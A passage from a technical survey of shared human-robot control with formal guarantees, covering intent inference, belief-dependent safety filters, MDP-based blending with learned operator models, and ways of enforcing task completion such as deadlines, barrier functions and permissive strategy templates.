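A command of 0.35 is still evidence for bay A, since an operator heading for bay B would probably go faster. Even a full-speed command leaves bay A with a small probability, which later commands can raise again. The update never becomes 0/0, because every command has a nonzero probability under every goal. But if r is near 0, the belief hardly changes, and if r is very large, one slip is almost as damaging as in the size-weighted rule.

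*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni et al., 2017) expresses the same idea in terms of cost, as exp(V(x) − Q(x, u)) for each goal. Q is the expected cost of giving command u now and then continuing to the goal. V is a smoothed minimum of Q over all commands and plays the role of Z.

Some methods base their belief about the goal on the operator's inputs alone and ignore the robot's contribution to the motion. If a robot that favours bay A drives towards it and then treats the movement as evidence, it becomes ever more certain of its own guess. Jiang and colleagues' rule can have this problem because it infers the goal from the car's position. Gao and colleagues largely avoid it by testing the operator's original command instead of the corrected one.

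Even a good model may take a long time to identify the operator's goal with confidence. In an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people steered a robot arm with a fork towards one of several bites of food. A system that helped only when its confidence in one goal was high enough did so for only 31% of the time on average, and first reached that level after 29.4 seconds. Javdani and colleagues' method instead chose actions useful for all the likely goals, such as turning the fork the right way and moving towards the plate. Users finished sooner and with less joystick input.

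More recent work extends both approaches. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) also bases assistance on the whole belief, and reports a proof that, when different goals call for different help, this gives lower expected regret than acting on the most likely goal. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) keeps the confidence threshold but arranges the objects on a table so that the robot can infer the goal quickly and reliably. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measures confidence by the gap between the two most likely goals and adds a weight that trades stability against responsiveness. Such a weight might have damped the swings in the parking experiment.

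### Goals that are not on the list

The probabilities of P1 and P2 add up to 1 even if the driver wants to turn round and leave. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses this with a particle filter, which tracks a changing collection of weighted guesses. The filter keeps generating new sets of goals while the operator steers, and weights each goal by how closely the direction of the operator's command matches that of the help the robot would give for that goal.

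*Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021) generates candidate goals from temporal-logic patterns with gaps, such as "never enter …" and "eventually visit …". The method fills the gaps with every region of interest to produce a list of formulas, then uses Bayes' rule to assign each a probability. It can represent an operator who wants to keep out of a region, which Ahlberg and Dimarogonas's method can't.

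A guiding controller couldn't use such new goals immediately, because computing a car's reachable sets for them would take too long during the drive.

### What a wrong guess can damage

In all four temporal-logic schemes, the safety guarantee does not depend on the guess about the operator's goal. Gao and colleagues' proof of recursive feasibility does not use the belief, which only helps to choose among commands that are already allowed. Jiang and colleagues apply their filter last, so the guess cannot override it. Guo and colleagues' β applies only to the soft task, and Ahlberg and Dimarogonas never make an estimated goal a hard requirement.

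The operator's choice of goal has no such protection, since a correction towards the wrong goal can make the right one unreachable.

When an update in Gao and colleagues' scheme produces 0/0, an allowed command still exists, but the formula for selecting one has no defined values to compare, so the software needs a default.

### Safety filters that depend on the belief

A guiding controller can overrule its operator, so it can stay safe without predicting what the operator will do. A self-driving car can't overrule a pedestrian, and it may barely move if it prepares for everything the pedestrian could do. If it prepares only for what seems likely, its safety depends on how well it infers the pedestrian's intentions.

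*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety filter for this second kind of problem. In its main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who is either on foot or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can move along the crossing at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in only one direction. The filter guards against everything a type of person could do if the probability it assigns to that type is at or above a threshold, such as 0.2. It ignores a type only while that probability is below the threshold, so it never rules one out permanently.

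The value function depends on the car's belief about the person's type as well as on the positions. It therefore accounts for what the car will learn in the next few seconds, and for the fact that the person may move deceptively to conceal their type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two ways of moving. The car swerved left, which drew the person into a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely in front of them.

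The guarantee rests on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that the person never does something that only the types below the threshold could do. They tested it in 1,000 simulated trials of a simplified version, small enough to solve accurately on a grid:

| What the car guards against | Failures, hypothesis true | Failures, hypothesis false | Mean time, hypothesis true |
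|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest type only | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| All types above the threshold, with no account of future learning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| The same types, with future learning included | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |
| Every type at all times | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |

The belief-space filter saves about a quarter of the time that full caution requires, but its guarantee doesn't hold when the inference is wrong. The full version has 18 state variables and needs neural networks to approximate the solution. In that version, the belief-space filter failed in 36.4% of trials against an adversary that violated the hypothesis. The fully cautious filter failed in 8.1%, but it didn't complete the task in 84.4%.

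*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) certifies such a filter without assuming that the inference or the neural network is always right. It uses conformal prediction to turn a count of simulated failures into a bound on the probability of failure. Hu ran 20,000 simulations of 10 seconds each, from random starting points that the filter classified as safe, and 438 of them failed. The certificate uses the smallest failure probability for which the chance of seeing 438 or fewer failures is at most 1 in 100,000. The certified safety level is 97.34%, slightly below the observed 97.81%.

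The inference had gone wrong in 475 of these runs, and 338 of those ended in failure. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting point whether the inference would be correct, and certified and used the filter only where it predicted a correct inference. Of 20,000 new runs from such starting points, 107 failed, which raised the certified level to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures, so the classifier had missed some cases where the inference would go wrong.

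The classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting points. Certifying the same safety level without the classifier requires a stricter margin everywhere, which rejects far more starting points. The quality of the inference therefore determines how often the car may use the filter. When the car may not use it, Hu suggests switching to a more cautious filter or, in assisted driving, handing control back to the driver.

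The certificate holds for starting points drawn the same way as in the simulations and for one fixed opponent, which Hu trained to be adversarial. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how such encounters typically unfold, which may be untrue if people react to what the car does.

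## Guarantees built on a statistical model of the operator

The safety guarantees of Gao and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues hold no matter how badly the operator steers. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) offer a weaker guarantee in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*. They estimate how often a particular person gives each command, then design the machine's commands so that the person and machine together succeed often enough. Cubuktepe and colleagues later replaced the original algorithm with one that interferes less.

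### A wheelchair and a vacuum cleaner

The main example is a wheelchair user who has to reach the exit of a room where a robot vacuum cleaner moves at random. The chair goes in the commanded direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise drifts to one side. Near the cleaner, a controller required to guarantee safety in the worst case might have no allowed command.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a situation with probabilities. It has a finite set of states, here the positions of the chair and the cleaner, and a probability P(s, u, s′) that command u takes the system from state s to state s′. A randomised strategy σ gives the probability σ(s, u) of each command u in each state s. Once the strategy is fixed, everything else is chance, so a computer can work out how likely a run is to satisfy the specification. For the wheelchair, the requirement is

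P(¬crash U exit) ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold such as 0.7. (Cubuktepe and colleagues write β for it.)

For other LTL formulas, Cubuktepe and colleagues combine the MDP with a Rabin automaton and look for groups of product states in which the machine can stay forever while meeting the automaton's acceptance condition. The requirement then becomes to reach one of these groups. Their algorithm treats the run as finished on arrival, so it does not correct what the operator does afterwards. This is a problem for tasks such as patrolling forever, though not for reaching an exit.

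Cubuktepe and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny MDP, which could represent a wheelchair crossing two aisles. At each aisle, the user has one option that works with probability 0.6 and another that works with probability 0.4, and a failure ends the run. A user who picks at random crosses both aisles with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one who always picks the better option does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose λ is 0.30.

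### Learning the operator's strategy

A strategy covering thousands of states is too large to write by hand, so participants first drive without help in a simulator. The algorithm then infers the strategy σ_h from their commands by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This version models the person's cost function as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the obstacle and to the goal, and finds the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. Each participant gets a separate model, which includes that person's mistakes.

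### Finding the closest strategy that meets the threshold

The next step is to "repair" σ_h, which means finding the strategy σ that meets the threshold while changing the probability of any command in any state as little as possible.

Searching for σ directly is hard because the success probability involves products of choice probabilities from different states. If the user picks the better option with probability p at the first aisle and q at the second, the success probability is (0.4 + 0.2p)(0.4 + 0.2q). With thousands of states, such products make the problem intractable.

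Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore use different unknowns. Let n(s, u) be the expected number of times that the machine carries out command u in state s during a run, and let N(s) be the sum of n(s, u) over all commands. The problem is then to minimise δ subject to three conditions:

1. N(s) = start(s) + the sum of n(s′, u) · P(s′, u, s) over all s′ and u, for every state s in which the run continues. Here start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. The machine leaves each state as often as it enters it.
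2. The sum of n(s, u) · P(s, u, target) over all s and u is at least λ. This sum is the probability of reaching the target.
3. |n(s, u) − σ_h(s, u) · N(s)| ≤ δ · N(s) for every s and u. Dividing by N(s) shows that no command's probability changes by more than δ.

The repaired strategy is σ(s, u) = n(s, u)/N(s). (The printed version of the third condition attaches σ_h to the wrong command, but the derivation makes the intended one clear.)

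The only remaining product of unknowns is δ · N(s). For any fixed δ, all the conditions are linear, and a standard solver can quickly check whether they have a solution. If they have one for some δ, they also have one for every larger δ, so bisection finds the smallest. In the aisle example, the conditions have a solution at 0.5 and 0.25, but not at 0.125 or 0.1875. The search converges to 0.239, at which the user picks the better option 73.9% of the time and crosses both aisles with probability 0.30. Ten tests determine δ to within 0.001.

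### Deriving the machine's share

The repaired strategy describes what the chair should do, so the machine's own strategy σ_m has to make up the difference. If the machine's share of the blend in state s is α(s), then

σ_m(s, u) = (σ(s, u) − (1 − α(s)) · σ_h(s, u)) / α(s)

The designers give the machine a larger share of control in states where the operator's strategy is likely to fail. If the machine's share α is 0.5 at both aisles, it has to pick the better option 97.7% of the time. A share of 0.4 is too small, because the machine would have to pick the better option 110% of the time. The smallest workable share is about 0.48.

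The original formulation by Jansen and colleagues puts the blend inside the optimisation, so it can detect when the machine's share is too small and search for the largest share the operator can keep. The bisection algorithm computes σ without using α, so it needs a separate check that σ(s, u) is at least (1 − α(s)) · σ_h(s, u) for every command. The machine needs full control in a state to eliminate a command that the operator sometimes gives there.

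Because the blend mixes probabilities, the chair in effect chooses at random between two commands, carrying out the machine's with probability α and the operator's otherwise. It therefore still carries out a dangerous command from the operator with probability 1 − α, and it may override a good one. A filter with exact allowed sets would block every dangerous command and leave good ones unchanged.

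### Results for the wheelchair and the drone

Five people took part in the wheelchair task and three in a drone task. The main wheelchair result is for one participant on an 8 by 8 grid with one moving obstacle, which gives 2,304 states. According to the learned model, this participant would reach the target safely with probability 0.546, short of the required 0.7. Bisection met the threshold without changing any probability by more than 0.03.

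Such small changes can be enough because they apply at every step. Over 20 steps, for example, reducing the per-step chance of a crash from 3% to 1.8% raises the chance of arriving from 54% to 70%.

The older, greedy method adjusts the model's transition probabilities bit by bit until the specification holds. It doesn't look for the smallest change, and on the same task it needed one of 0.15. (Jansen and colleagues had reported 0.27 for what appears to be the same participant, and the later paper doesn't explain the difference.) The gap between the methods widened on larger grids:

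| States | Largest change, greedy | Time, greedy | Largest change, bisection | Time, bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.145 | 14 s | 0.031 | 31 s |
| 14,400 | 0.339 | 251 s | 0.050 | 452 s |
| 40,000 | 0.373 | 913 s | 0.048 | 1,682 s |

Bisection takes longer to finish, but on the largest grid it had matched the greedy result after 336 seconds. All of this computation happens before the drive, so the machine only has to do the blending during the drive.

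These figures come from models. The closest thing to a live test is in the 2016 paper, where one participant drove again with the machine's help, and the machine mostly corrected deliberate mistakes in the participant's commands. In simulation, the blended strategy avoided a crash in roughly 70% of runs, but the simulation drew the operator's commands from the model, so it could only confirm the calculation.

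In the drone task, the operator patrols three regions in turn while avoiding two restricted zones and two enemy aircraft. Cubuktepe and colleagues varied both the required success probability and a limit on the expected time to the next region. The table gives the largest change to the operator's strategy:

| Required success probability | Time limit 20 | Time limit 40 | Time limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
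| 0.7 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.598 | 0.163 | 0.100 |

Under the loosest requirements, the drone does nearly what the operator would have done. Under the strictest, a command that the operator gives 70% of the time in some state might occur only 10% of the time. Most of this deviation comes from the time limit. Cutting the limit from 80 to 20 adds at least 0.3 to the deviation, while raising the required probability from 0.7 to 0.9 at a limit of 80 adds less than 0.05.

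The time limit is also weaker than it appears, because it applies to an average that includes failed runs, which count only the steps before the failure. If 70% of flights arrive after 25 steps and 30% crash after 5, the average is 19, which satisfies a limit of 20 even though no flight arrives within 20 steps.

The success threshold applies to one leg of the patrol at a time. If each leg succeeds with probability 0.7, the drone completes a round of three legs with probability 0.34 and ten legs with probability 0.03.

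### An average over the model

The guarantee holds on average over the cleaner's movements, the machine's random choices and the operator's modelled choices, not for any particular command.

The aisle example shows what happens if the model of the user is wrong. With α = 0.5, the blend crosses both aisles with probability 0.30 if the user picks at random, as the model assumes. If the user always picks the worse option, the probability falls to 0.25, which is below the threshold, even though the machine works as designed. If the user always picks the better option, the probability rises to 0.36.

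If the model is nearly right, the success probability can fall only a limited amount below the promised value. Suppose that in every state, changing at most a fraction η of the model's commands would make it match the real operator. The success probability over N steps is then at most N(1 − α)η lower than promised. With 20 steps, α = 0.5 and η = 0.02, this limit is 0.2, so a promised 0.7 could be as low as 0.5. Designers could allow for this by aiming above the required threshold, but the higher target would take more control from the operator.

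The model describes people driving without help, so it is especially likely to be wrong once the machine starts helping. Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that operators intend every command to satisfy the specification and don't adapt to the assistance. But a user who learns that the chair avoids the cleaner may stop watching for it. Collecting new data from assisted drives and repeating the calculation might help, but the new assistance could change the user's behaviour again.

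In the preprint, Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the modelled drone operator's probabilities by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and recomputed the machine's strategy each time. The repair remained small, between 0.032 and 0.037 for a threshold of 0.7, but the machine's strategy changed by up to 0.17, 0.27 and 0.51 respectively. The experiment shows that the method can accommodate many different operators if it has a correct model of each. It doesn't address the concern above, because it didn't test the old strategy with an operator who had changed.

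### How many demonstrations are enough

Cubuktepe and colleagues estimate that 1,060 demonstrations are needed for the success probability under the learned strategy to be within 0.05 of the real operator's, with 99% confidence. They do not report how many they collected. The number matches Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to be from the true average. The chance of an error larger than γ is at most 2exp(−2nγ²), so

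n ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060

For an error of 0.1, the same formula gives the 265 samples in the 2016 paper.

Both papers count each command as a sample, but the inequality requires independent samples, and commands within one drive depend on each other. Each sample should be a whole drive that either succeeds or fails, and 1,060 drives are a lot for one wheelchair user to complete. Even then, the inequality applies to the success rate of the recorded drives, not to the strategy fitted to them. If the user reacts to something that the features leave out, such as the cleaner's noise, the model will remain wrong no matter how many drives it is fitted to.

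Recent work also repairs individual runs. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a recorded run that makes it satisfy a specification written as a tree of subtasks, and proposes using the result to correct the plans of an untrusted planner. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) applies such repairs to human demonstrations. For example, if a drive should have visited two of three goals but didn't, the method finds the closest drive that does. Repaired demonstrations make sense for teaching a machine the task, but they would be useless for modelling the operator because they no longer contain the mistakes that the machine has to compensate for.

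### Worst cases within a learned model

Another option is to learn a model of the operator and then guard against everything the model could do. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* tries this for a driver following another car. A learning algorithm feeds different time gaps to a driver simulated with the cognitive architecture ACT-R and constructs a small automaton that reproduces the driver's responses. A solver then treats driving as a game and computes when the car should intervene.

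The automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of a state and one of four gap sizes. It is deterministic, so the modelled driver has only one possible response in each case. The worst case therefore covers sensor errors but hardly any variation in the driver. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the human behaves as the automaton does. It proposes testing the controller against the full cognitive simulation and relearning the automaton from any failures, but the case study did not include this loop or any human drivers. In the printed trace, the driver twice chooses an acceleration of −2 or 0 and the car accelerates at 1, even though the active mode should leave the driver's choice unchanged.

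A richer driver model would have more states and make the game harder to solve. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe this interplay between realistic models, manageable computation and strong guarantees as a general challenge for formal synthesis in robotics.

### Deciding who should act

Fu and Topcu's switching policies also depend on probabilities for the operator, but these describe how well the operator carries out an action, not which action they would choose. The policy determines whether the person or the machine acts, and which action the person is to take.

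Fu and Topcu use separate MDPs to model the machine in control, the operator in control, and the operator's attention. The machine can prompt the operator to pay more or less attention. Combining the three MDPs with an automaton for the LTL formula gives one large MDP, in which the designer weights the task against the operator's effort. For the robot arm that clears a table, the policy that ignores effort prompts the operator to pay attention at once and lets them pick up everything, while the policy that only minimises effort leaves everything to the machine. With weights of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for effort, the operator handles the large object, and the machine takes over if the operator then fails to pick up the small one.

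This method does not guarantee a minimum success probability. It also discounts later successes, by a factor of 0.98 per step in the arm example, so a certain success 35 steps away has a value of only about 0.5. In a second example, a robot crosses a grid with varied terrain and should avoid obstacles, but the printed formula contains □◇¬Unsafe. That only requires the robot to be off the obstacles infinitely often, so it may hit them in between. The formula should contain □¬Unsafe.

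Fu and Topcu assume that the models are given and that a tired operator performs as well as a fresh one. They suggest using a separate performance model for each mental state.

Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) also model attention in *From Proposal to Execution*, but they separate proposing an action from carrying it out. If the machine suggests crossing a bridge, for example, an attentive operator accepts or rejects the suggestion, while an inattentive one may ignore it. They prove that the whole process is still an MDP, so ordinary planning methods apply. A designer could therefore, in principle, add a success threshold like λ, although their framework doesn't include one.

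Switching could even keep the probability of completing the task above a threshold λ without a model of the operator. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) derives a lower bound on the probability that a learning robot can still complete its task in the time left. For example, if each move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot one step back, a robot three moves from its goal with five moves left succeeds with probability 0.926. With only three moves left, the probability is 0.729. The paper's setting has no operator, but a guiding controller could use the same bound. It could let the person drive while every possible outcome of the next command keeps the bound above λ, and otherwise take over until the task is done. The person may therefore lose control for the rest of the run.

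### Commands read from brain signals

With a brain-machine interface, even an operator who makes no mistakes can produce wrong commands, because the software may misread the signals. A randomised strategy can represent both operator mistakes and software misreadings. If the designers learn the strategy from the interface's output, it includes the misreadings automatically.

Topcu's *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems* describes a controller for a wheelchair steered by brain signals. A classifier turns the signals into probabilities over commands, and the controller uses them to update its belief about which task the user has in mind. It then blends a policy based on the signals with the policy of a roughly rational user, subject to a safety constraint. As the classifier's noise increased, the reported success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.77 and then 0.57, and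 the completion time rose from 28 to 42 and then 78 seconds. At the highest noise level, the assistance did not make up for the noisy interface. The project listed a study with human users as future work.

Beraldo, Tonin and Millan (2022), in *Shared Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation via BMI*, tested their system with thirteen healthy participants, who steered a mobile robot through a crowded office both with a keyboard and with an interface that distinguishes two imagined movements. The robot combines several policies to infer where the user most probably expects it to go next. The method is designed to match the user's expectations, not to keep the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula above a threshold.

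## Making sure the task gets finished

A guiding controller can keep a task achievable at every step, yet the task may never be finished. Suppose the cart is at x = 3 and the operator commands 3 − x at every step to hold it there. Gusts can then move the cart only between 2.9 and 3.1. Both bays remain within reach, so the controller forwards every command, and the cart never parks.

### Two published claims

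Gao and colleagues promise "mission completion" in the abstract of their parking paper, but they only prove that an allowed command always exists. Their algorithm reports success when the car reaches T1 or T2, and infeasibility when every allowed command set is empty. If the driver keeps the car moving without ever reaching T1 or T2, the algorithm runs forever and reports neither.

Correcting the operator's commands doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished. The controller picks a replacement near the operator's command, whether or not it brings the car closer to a bay, so a driver who keeps steering at O2 may just stop safely in front of it. The paper's conclusion claims only that the operator can't make the car violate the specified "invariances", which is closer to what the theorem supports. The recursive feasibility that Gao and colleagues prove for temporal logic trees has the same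 limit.

Guo and colleagues make a stronger claim. Their Theorem 4 states that the hard task "is satisfied for all time", and the objective it refers to includes the condition "given all possible human inputs". The proof combines a plan that satisfies the hard task with the lemma about κ, which shows only that the robot stays out of trap states.

In the second simulation, the hard task is to visit r2, r3 and r8 infinitely often. If the robot can get from every room to every other, there are no trap states and κ is 1 everywhere. An operator who always commands −u_r then holds the robot still in a corridor, so it never visits r2 again, and the theorem is false for this task. Avoiding trap states is enough for a hard task that only forbids things, such as entering r5.

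The theorem would hold with an added assumption about the operator. Loizou and Kumar's robot reaches its goal if the operator eventually stops giving commands. For a patrol, it would suffice if the operator repeatedly left the robot alone long enough to complete a full round. The assumption doesn't restrict the operator, but completion then depends on what the operator does.

### Why liveness has no largest set of strategies

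Here, a strategy is a rule that may permit several commands at each step, depending on the run so far. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows every run the other allows, and others too. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) shows that a safety task always has a most permissive winning strategy. Least restrictive shields follow this strategy.

Parking has no such strategy. Consider a rule that lets the operator hover for up to 10 steps and then requires the cart to drive to a bay. The cart always parks under this rule, and it would with a limit of 1,000 steps or any other number. A strategy that allowed everything these rules allow would have to permit hovering after any number of steps, so the operator could hover forever and the cart might never park.

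Bernet and colleagues prove the general result for games on finite graphs. If a game has a most permissive winning strategy, every run that stays among the winning states wins, so the game is essentially a safety game. For parking, any guarantee of completion must therefore forbid some delays even though the operator could still finish after them.

### Deadlines

The simplest remedy is a deadline. "In bay A by step 10" is a safety property, because any violation is visible at step 10.

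The controller can reuse the sets Rₙ from the backward computation. With n steps left, the cart has to be in Rₙ, and each command must take it into Rₙ₋₁ under every gust. The number of steps left falls by one each time, so the cart is in the bay when no steps are left. The proof of recursive feasibility had no quantity that decreased at each step in this way.

Suppose the cart starts at x = 3 in still air and the operator commands 0 throughout. The controller forwards the first eight commands unchanged. It changes the ninth to 0.2 and the tenth to 0.9, and the cart arrives at x = 4.1.

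Waiting also reduces the operator's choices. If the same deadline applies to bay B, the cart needs six steps to guarantee reaching it from x = 3. The fifth command, given with six steps left, must therefore be at least 0.6 to keep B achievable. If the operator commands 0 instead, perhaps to look around before driving to B, the controller passes the command on because A is still achievable, and the cart ends up in A.

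Jiang and colleagues prove completion in this way for tasks with a fixed end time. Their theorem applies if the tree passes the check for leaking corners, the car starts in the root set, and every command until the end time comes from the allowed set, which changes with time. The theorem doesn't cover gusts, which aren't in their model.

The parking example also sets a minimum speed on the street, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the stretch. A minimum speed is a safety property that rules out standing still, but it doesn't rule out driving in circles.

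The designer still has to choose the deadline. The cart isn't guaranteed to reach bay B from the start of the track in fewer than nine steps, so a shorter deadline rules out B. A very long deadline lets the operator idle for most of the run.

### Barrier functions that include the time left

A barrier function can enforce a deadline written in signal temporal logic if the function depends on time as well as on the state. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. For the cart and bay A, this gives

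b = (10 − k) − (4 − x)/0.9

where k is the current step and 0.9 is the cart's forward speed against the worst gust. Each step of hovering lowers b by 1. With b in place of h, the cart's barrier condition becomes

u ≥ 1 − 0.9γb

If the operator again commands 0 from x = 3 in still air, the filter sends these commands:

| Command number | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
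| γ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

With γ = 1, the filter sends the same commands as the one based on Rₙ. A smaller γ shortens the time the operator may wait. With γ = 0.1, the cart would have to move forward at 0.2 from the first step, so the operator couldn't pause at all.

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a robot steered by a learning program instead of a person. In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving charging stations at least once in every window of 90 steps. It satisfied the specification in 99.56% of cases during training. In a harder task, with two randomly moving targets and one moving charger, the rate fell to 95.2%.

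Most of the failures were late arrivals. The program that computes the correction uses a slack variable ε when the robot can't move fast enough. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is at most ε/γ time steps late. However, the program penalises ε without capping it, so the theorem gives no fixed limit on the delay.

The robot also collected less reward than an unconstrained one, because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward. It often has to leave earlier than necessary, since the travel time allows for the charger moving away at top speed for all the remaining time. A human operator would face the same interruptions.

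More complicated formulas need a more general construction. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) used time-varying barrier functions to reduce the computation for teams of robots. According to *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), earlier barrier methods handle only part of signal temporal logic and work poorly with nested temporal operators.

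Das and colleagues instead construct a tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time. They choose the tube so that every path inside it satisfies the formula, then derive a barrier function that keeps the machine inside. An optimiser checks the tube at a finite number of sample points, and limits on how fast the relevant functions can change extend the result to the points in between.

The tube can take away the operator's choice of goal. On the cart's track, a ball is an interval. If the task is to be in either bay at step 10, every point of the interval at that step must lie in a bay, so the whole interval lies in A or in B. The optimiser therefore picks the bay before the drive starts. Computing one tube per bay would restore the choice but require more computation.

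### Counters

A task such as recharging infinitely often needs a limit that resets after each recharge. Bernet and colleagues derive this limit from the map. Suppose a robot in a nine-room building has to keep returning to the room with the charger. A counter records how many times the robot has entered other rooms since it last charged. The ninth such entry counts as a loss, which turns the task into a safety game.

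The limit of eight comes from memoryless strategies, which always permit the same moves from the same room. If such a strategy let the robot enter a room twice without charging in between, it would also let the robot repeat that loop forever. A winning memoryless strategy therefore allows at most one entry to each of the eight other rooms between charges, so the counter excludes none of them. For tasks with several levels of priority, the construction uses one counter per level.

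The resulting strategy includes every strategy that keeps the counts within their limits, as *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) points out, so it isn't limited to memoryless behaviour.

The operator may therefore visit rooms in any order as long as enough entries remain to get back to the charger. Visiting the same two rooms five times each before recharging would take ten entries, so the controller would step in, even if the battery could easily last that long. A designer can raise the limit, but some limit has to remain.

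### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid a fixed limit. A strategy template is a set of conditions on the moves in a graph, and any strategy that meets all of them wins. The conditions are of three kinds:

- The machine must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely often.
- If it is infinitely often in a state where a live group of moves starts, it must make some move from that group infinitely often.

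For the hovering cart, driving on towards the bay would form a live group, so the operator may wait for any finite time but not forever.

Templates still exclude some winning strategies. Suppose a robot can get from a hall to its charger through a door that the wind may blow shut, or along a corridor that is always open. An operator could normally use the door and take the corridor only after the door blows shut. The robot would charge infinitely often whatever the wind does. But the template puts the corridor in a live group, so the robot has to use it infinitely often even if the door never blows shut. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) also gives examples of excluded strategies in games where both sides move at the same time.

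A live group sets no time limit, so no finite delay violates it and a filter can't tell when to step in. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this with a shield that makes progress more likely the longer it has stalled. The shield works on a policy that gives each action a probability:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by γ for each time the policy has already taken it.
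3. It raises the probability of each action in a live group by γ for each visit to the group's starting states since the policy last took an action from the group.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes every action at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

Suppose a policy at x = 3 waits with probability 0.99 and drives on with probability 0.01, and θ is 0.1. With γ = 1, the chance of driving on rises to about a half after one wait, and driving on becomes certain after nine. With γ = 0.1, these points come after 10 and 89 waits. The threshold makes progress certain, but it also suppresses rare choices. On the first step, it rules out driving on, because the policy gives that action a probability of only 0.01.

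Each live group has its own counter, which resets only when the policy takes an action from that group. A robot that keeps approaching the last door and turning back therefore becomes increasingly likely to go through it.

Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded run from a winning state satisfies the specification, either with certainty or with probability 1, depending on how the template treats chance. They also prove that, for runs of any given length, small enough values of γ and θ leave every run that could still satisfy the specification almost as likely as it would be without the shield. With such small values, the shield hardly interferes early on but may take a very long time to enforce progress. The user can change γ during the run, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

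Tests of the shield used 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. A robot had learned to collect rewards, and the shield had to make it keep visiting a separate region. In runs of 100,000 steps, raising γ increased visits and reduced reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far from the rewards.

The comparison method added random moves to the robot's policy. If every part of a grid is reachable from every other, a policy that gives every action some probability already visits the region infinitely often with probability 1, though the visits may be extremely rare. "Infinitely often" is therefore a weak requirement here. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than the robot with random moves.

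In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A shield that enforces only safety can prevent a crash but can't guide the lander to the pad, so Anand and colleagues used their own shield to steer it there.

None of these tests involved a human operator. A person gives one command at a time, not a list of probabilities, so a guiding controller would have to learn a model of the operator or assign the actual command a probability just below 1. The shield would then override pauses at random, and an override would become more likely the longer a pause lasted. If γ is small, the operator could wait longer than under a strict deadline, but wouldn't know when the machine was about to move.

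## When the operator's task conflicts with the machine's other tasks

A command can be safe and still interfere with the machine's other tasks. Suppose a robot carries packages from a loading point to a delivery point, and the operator wants each package to pass an inspection point on the way. The detour is safe, but it delays every delivery. The planner has to decide which task to neglect and how much.

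### Infinite and graded costs

The planner of Guo and colleagues gives an infinite penalty for breaking a hard requirement and a finite penalty, weighted by β, for breaking a soft one. Baran and colleagues use this kind of planner for a package robot. Its hard task is to keep picking up and delivering packages while staying out of a hazardous region, and its soft task is to take packages through region r3 for inspection. The robot skips the inspection when β = 10, but when β = 1,000 it adds two moves to every round to visit r3 and return.

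Guo and colleagues' printed formula would not produce this behaviour. It counts only propositions that are true in a region and shouldn't be. It therefore penalises entering a corridor that the soft task forbids, but not missing a required visit, whatever the value of β. The software presumably also counts propositions that should be true and aren't, since the robot's plan did change with β.

### The hybrid distance

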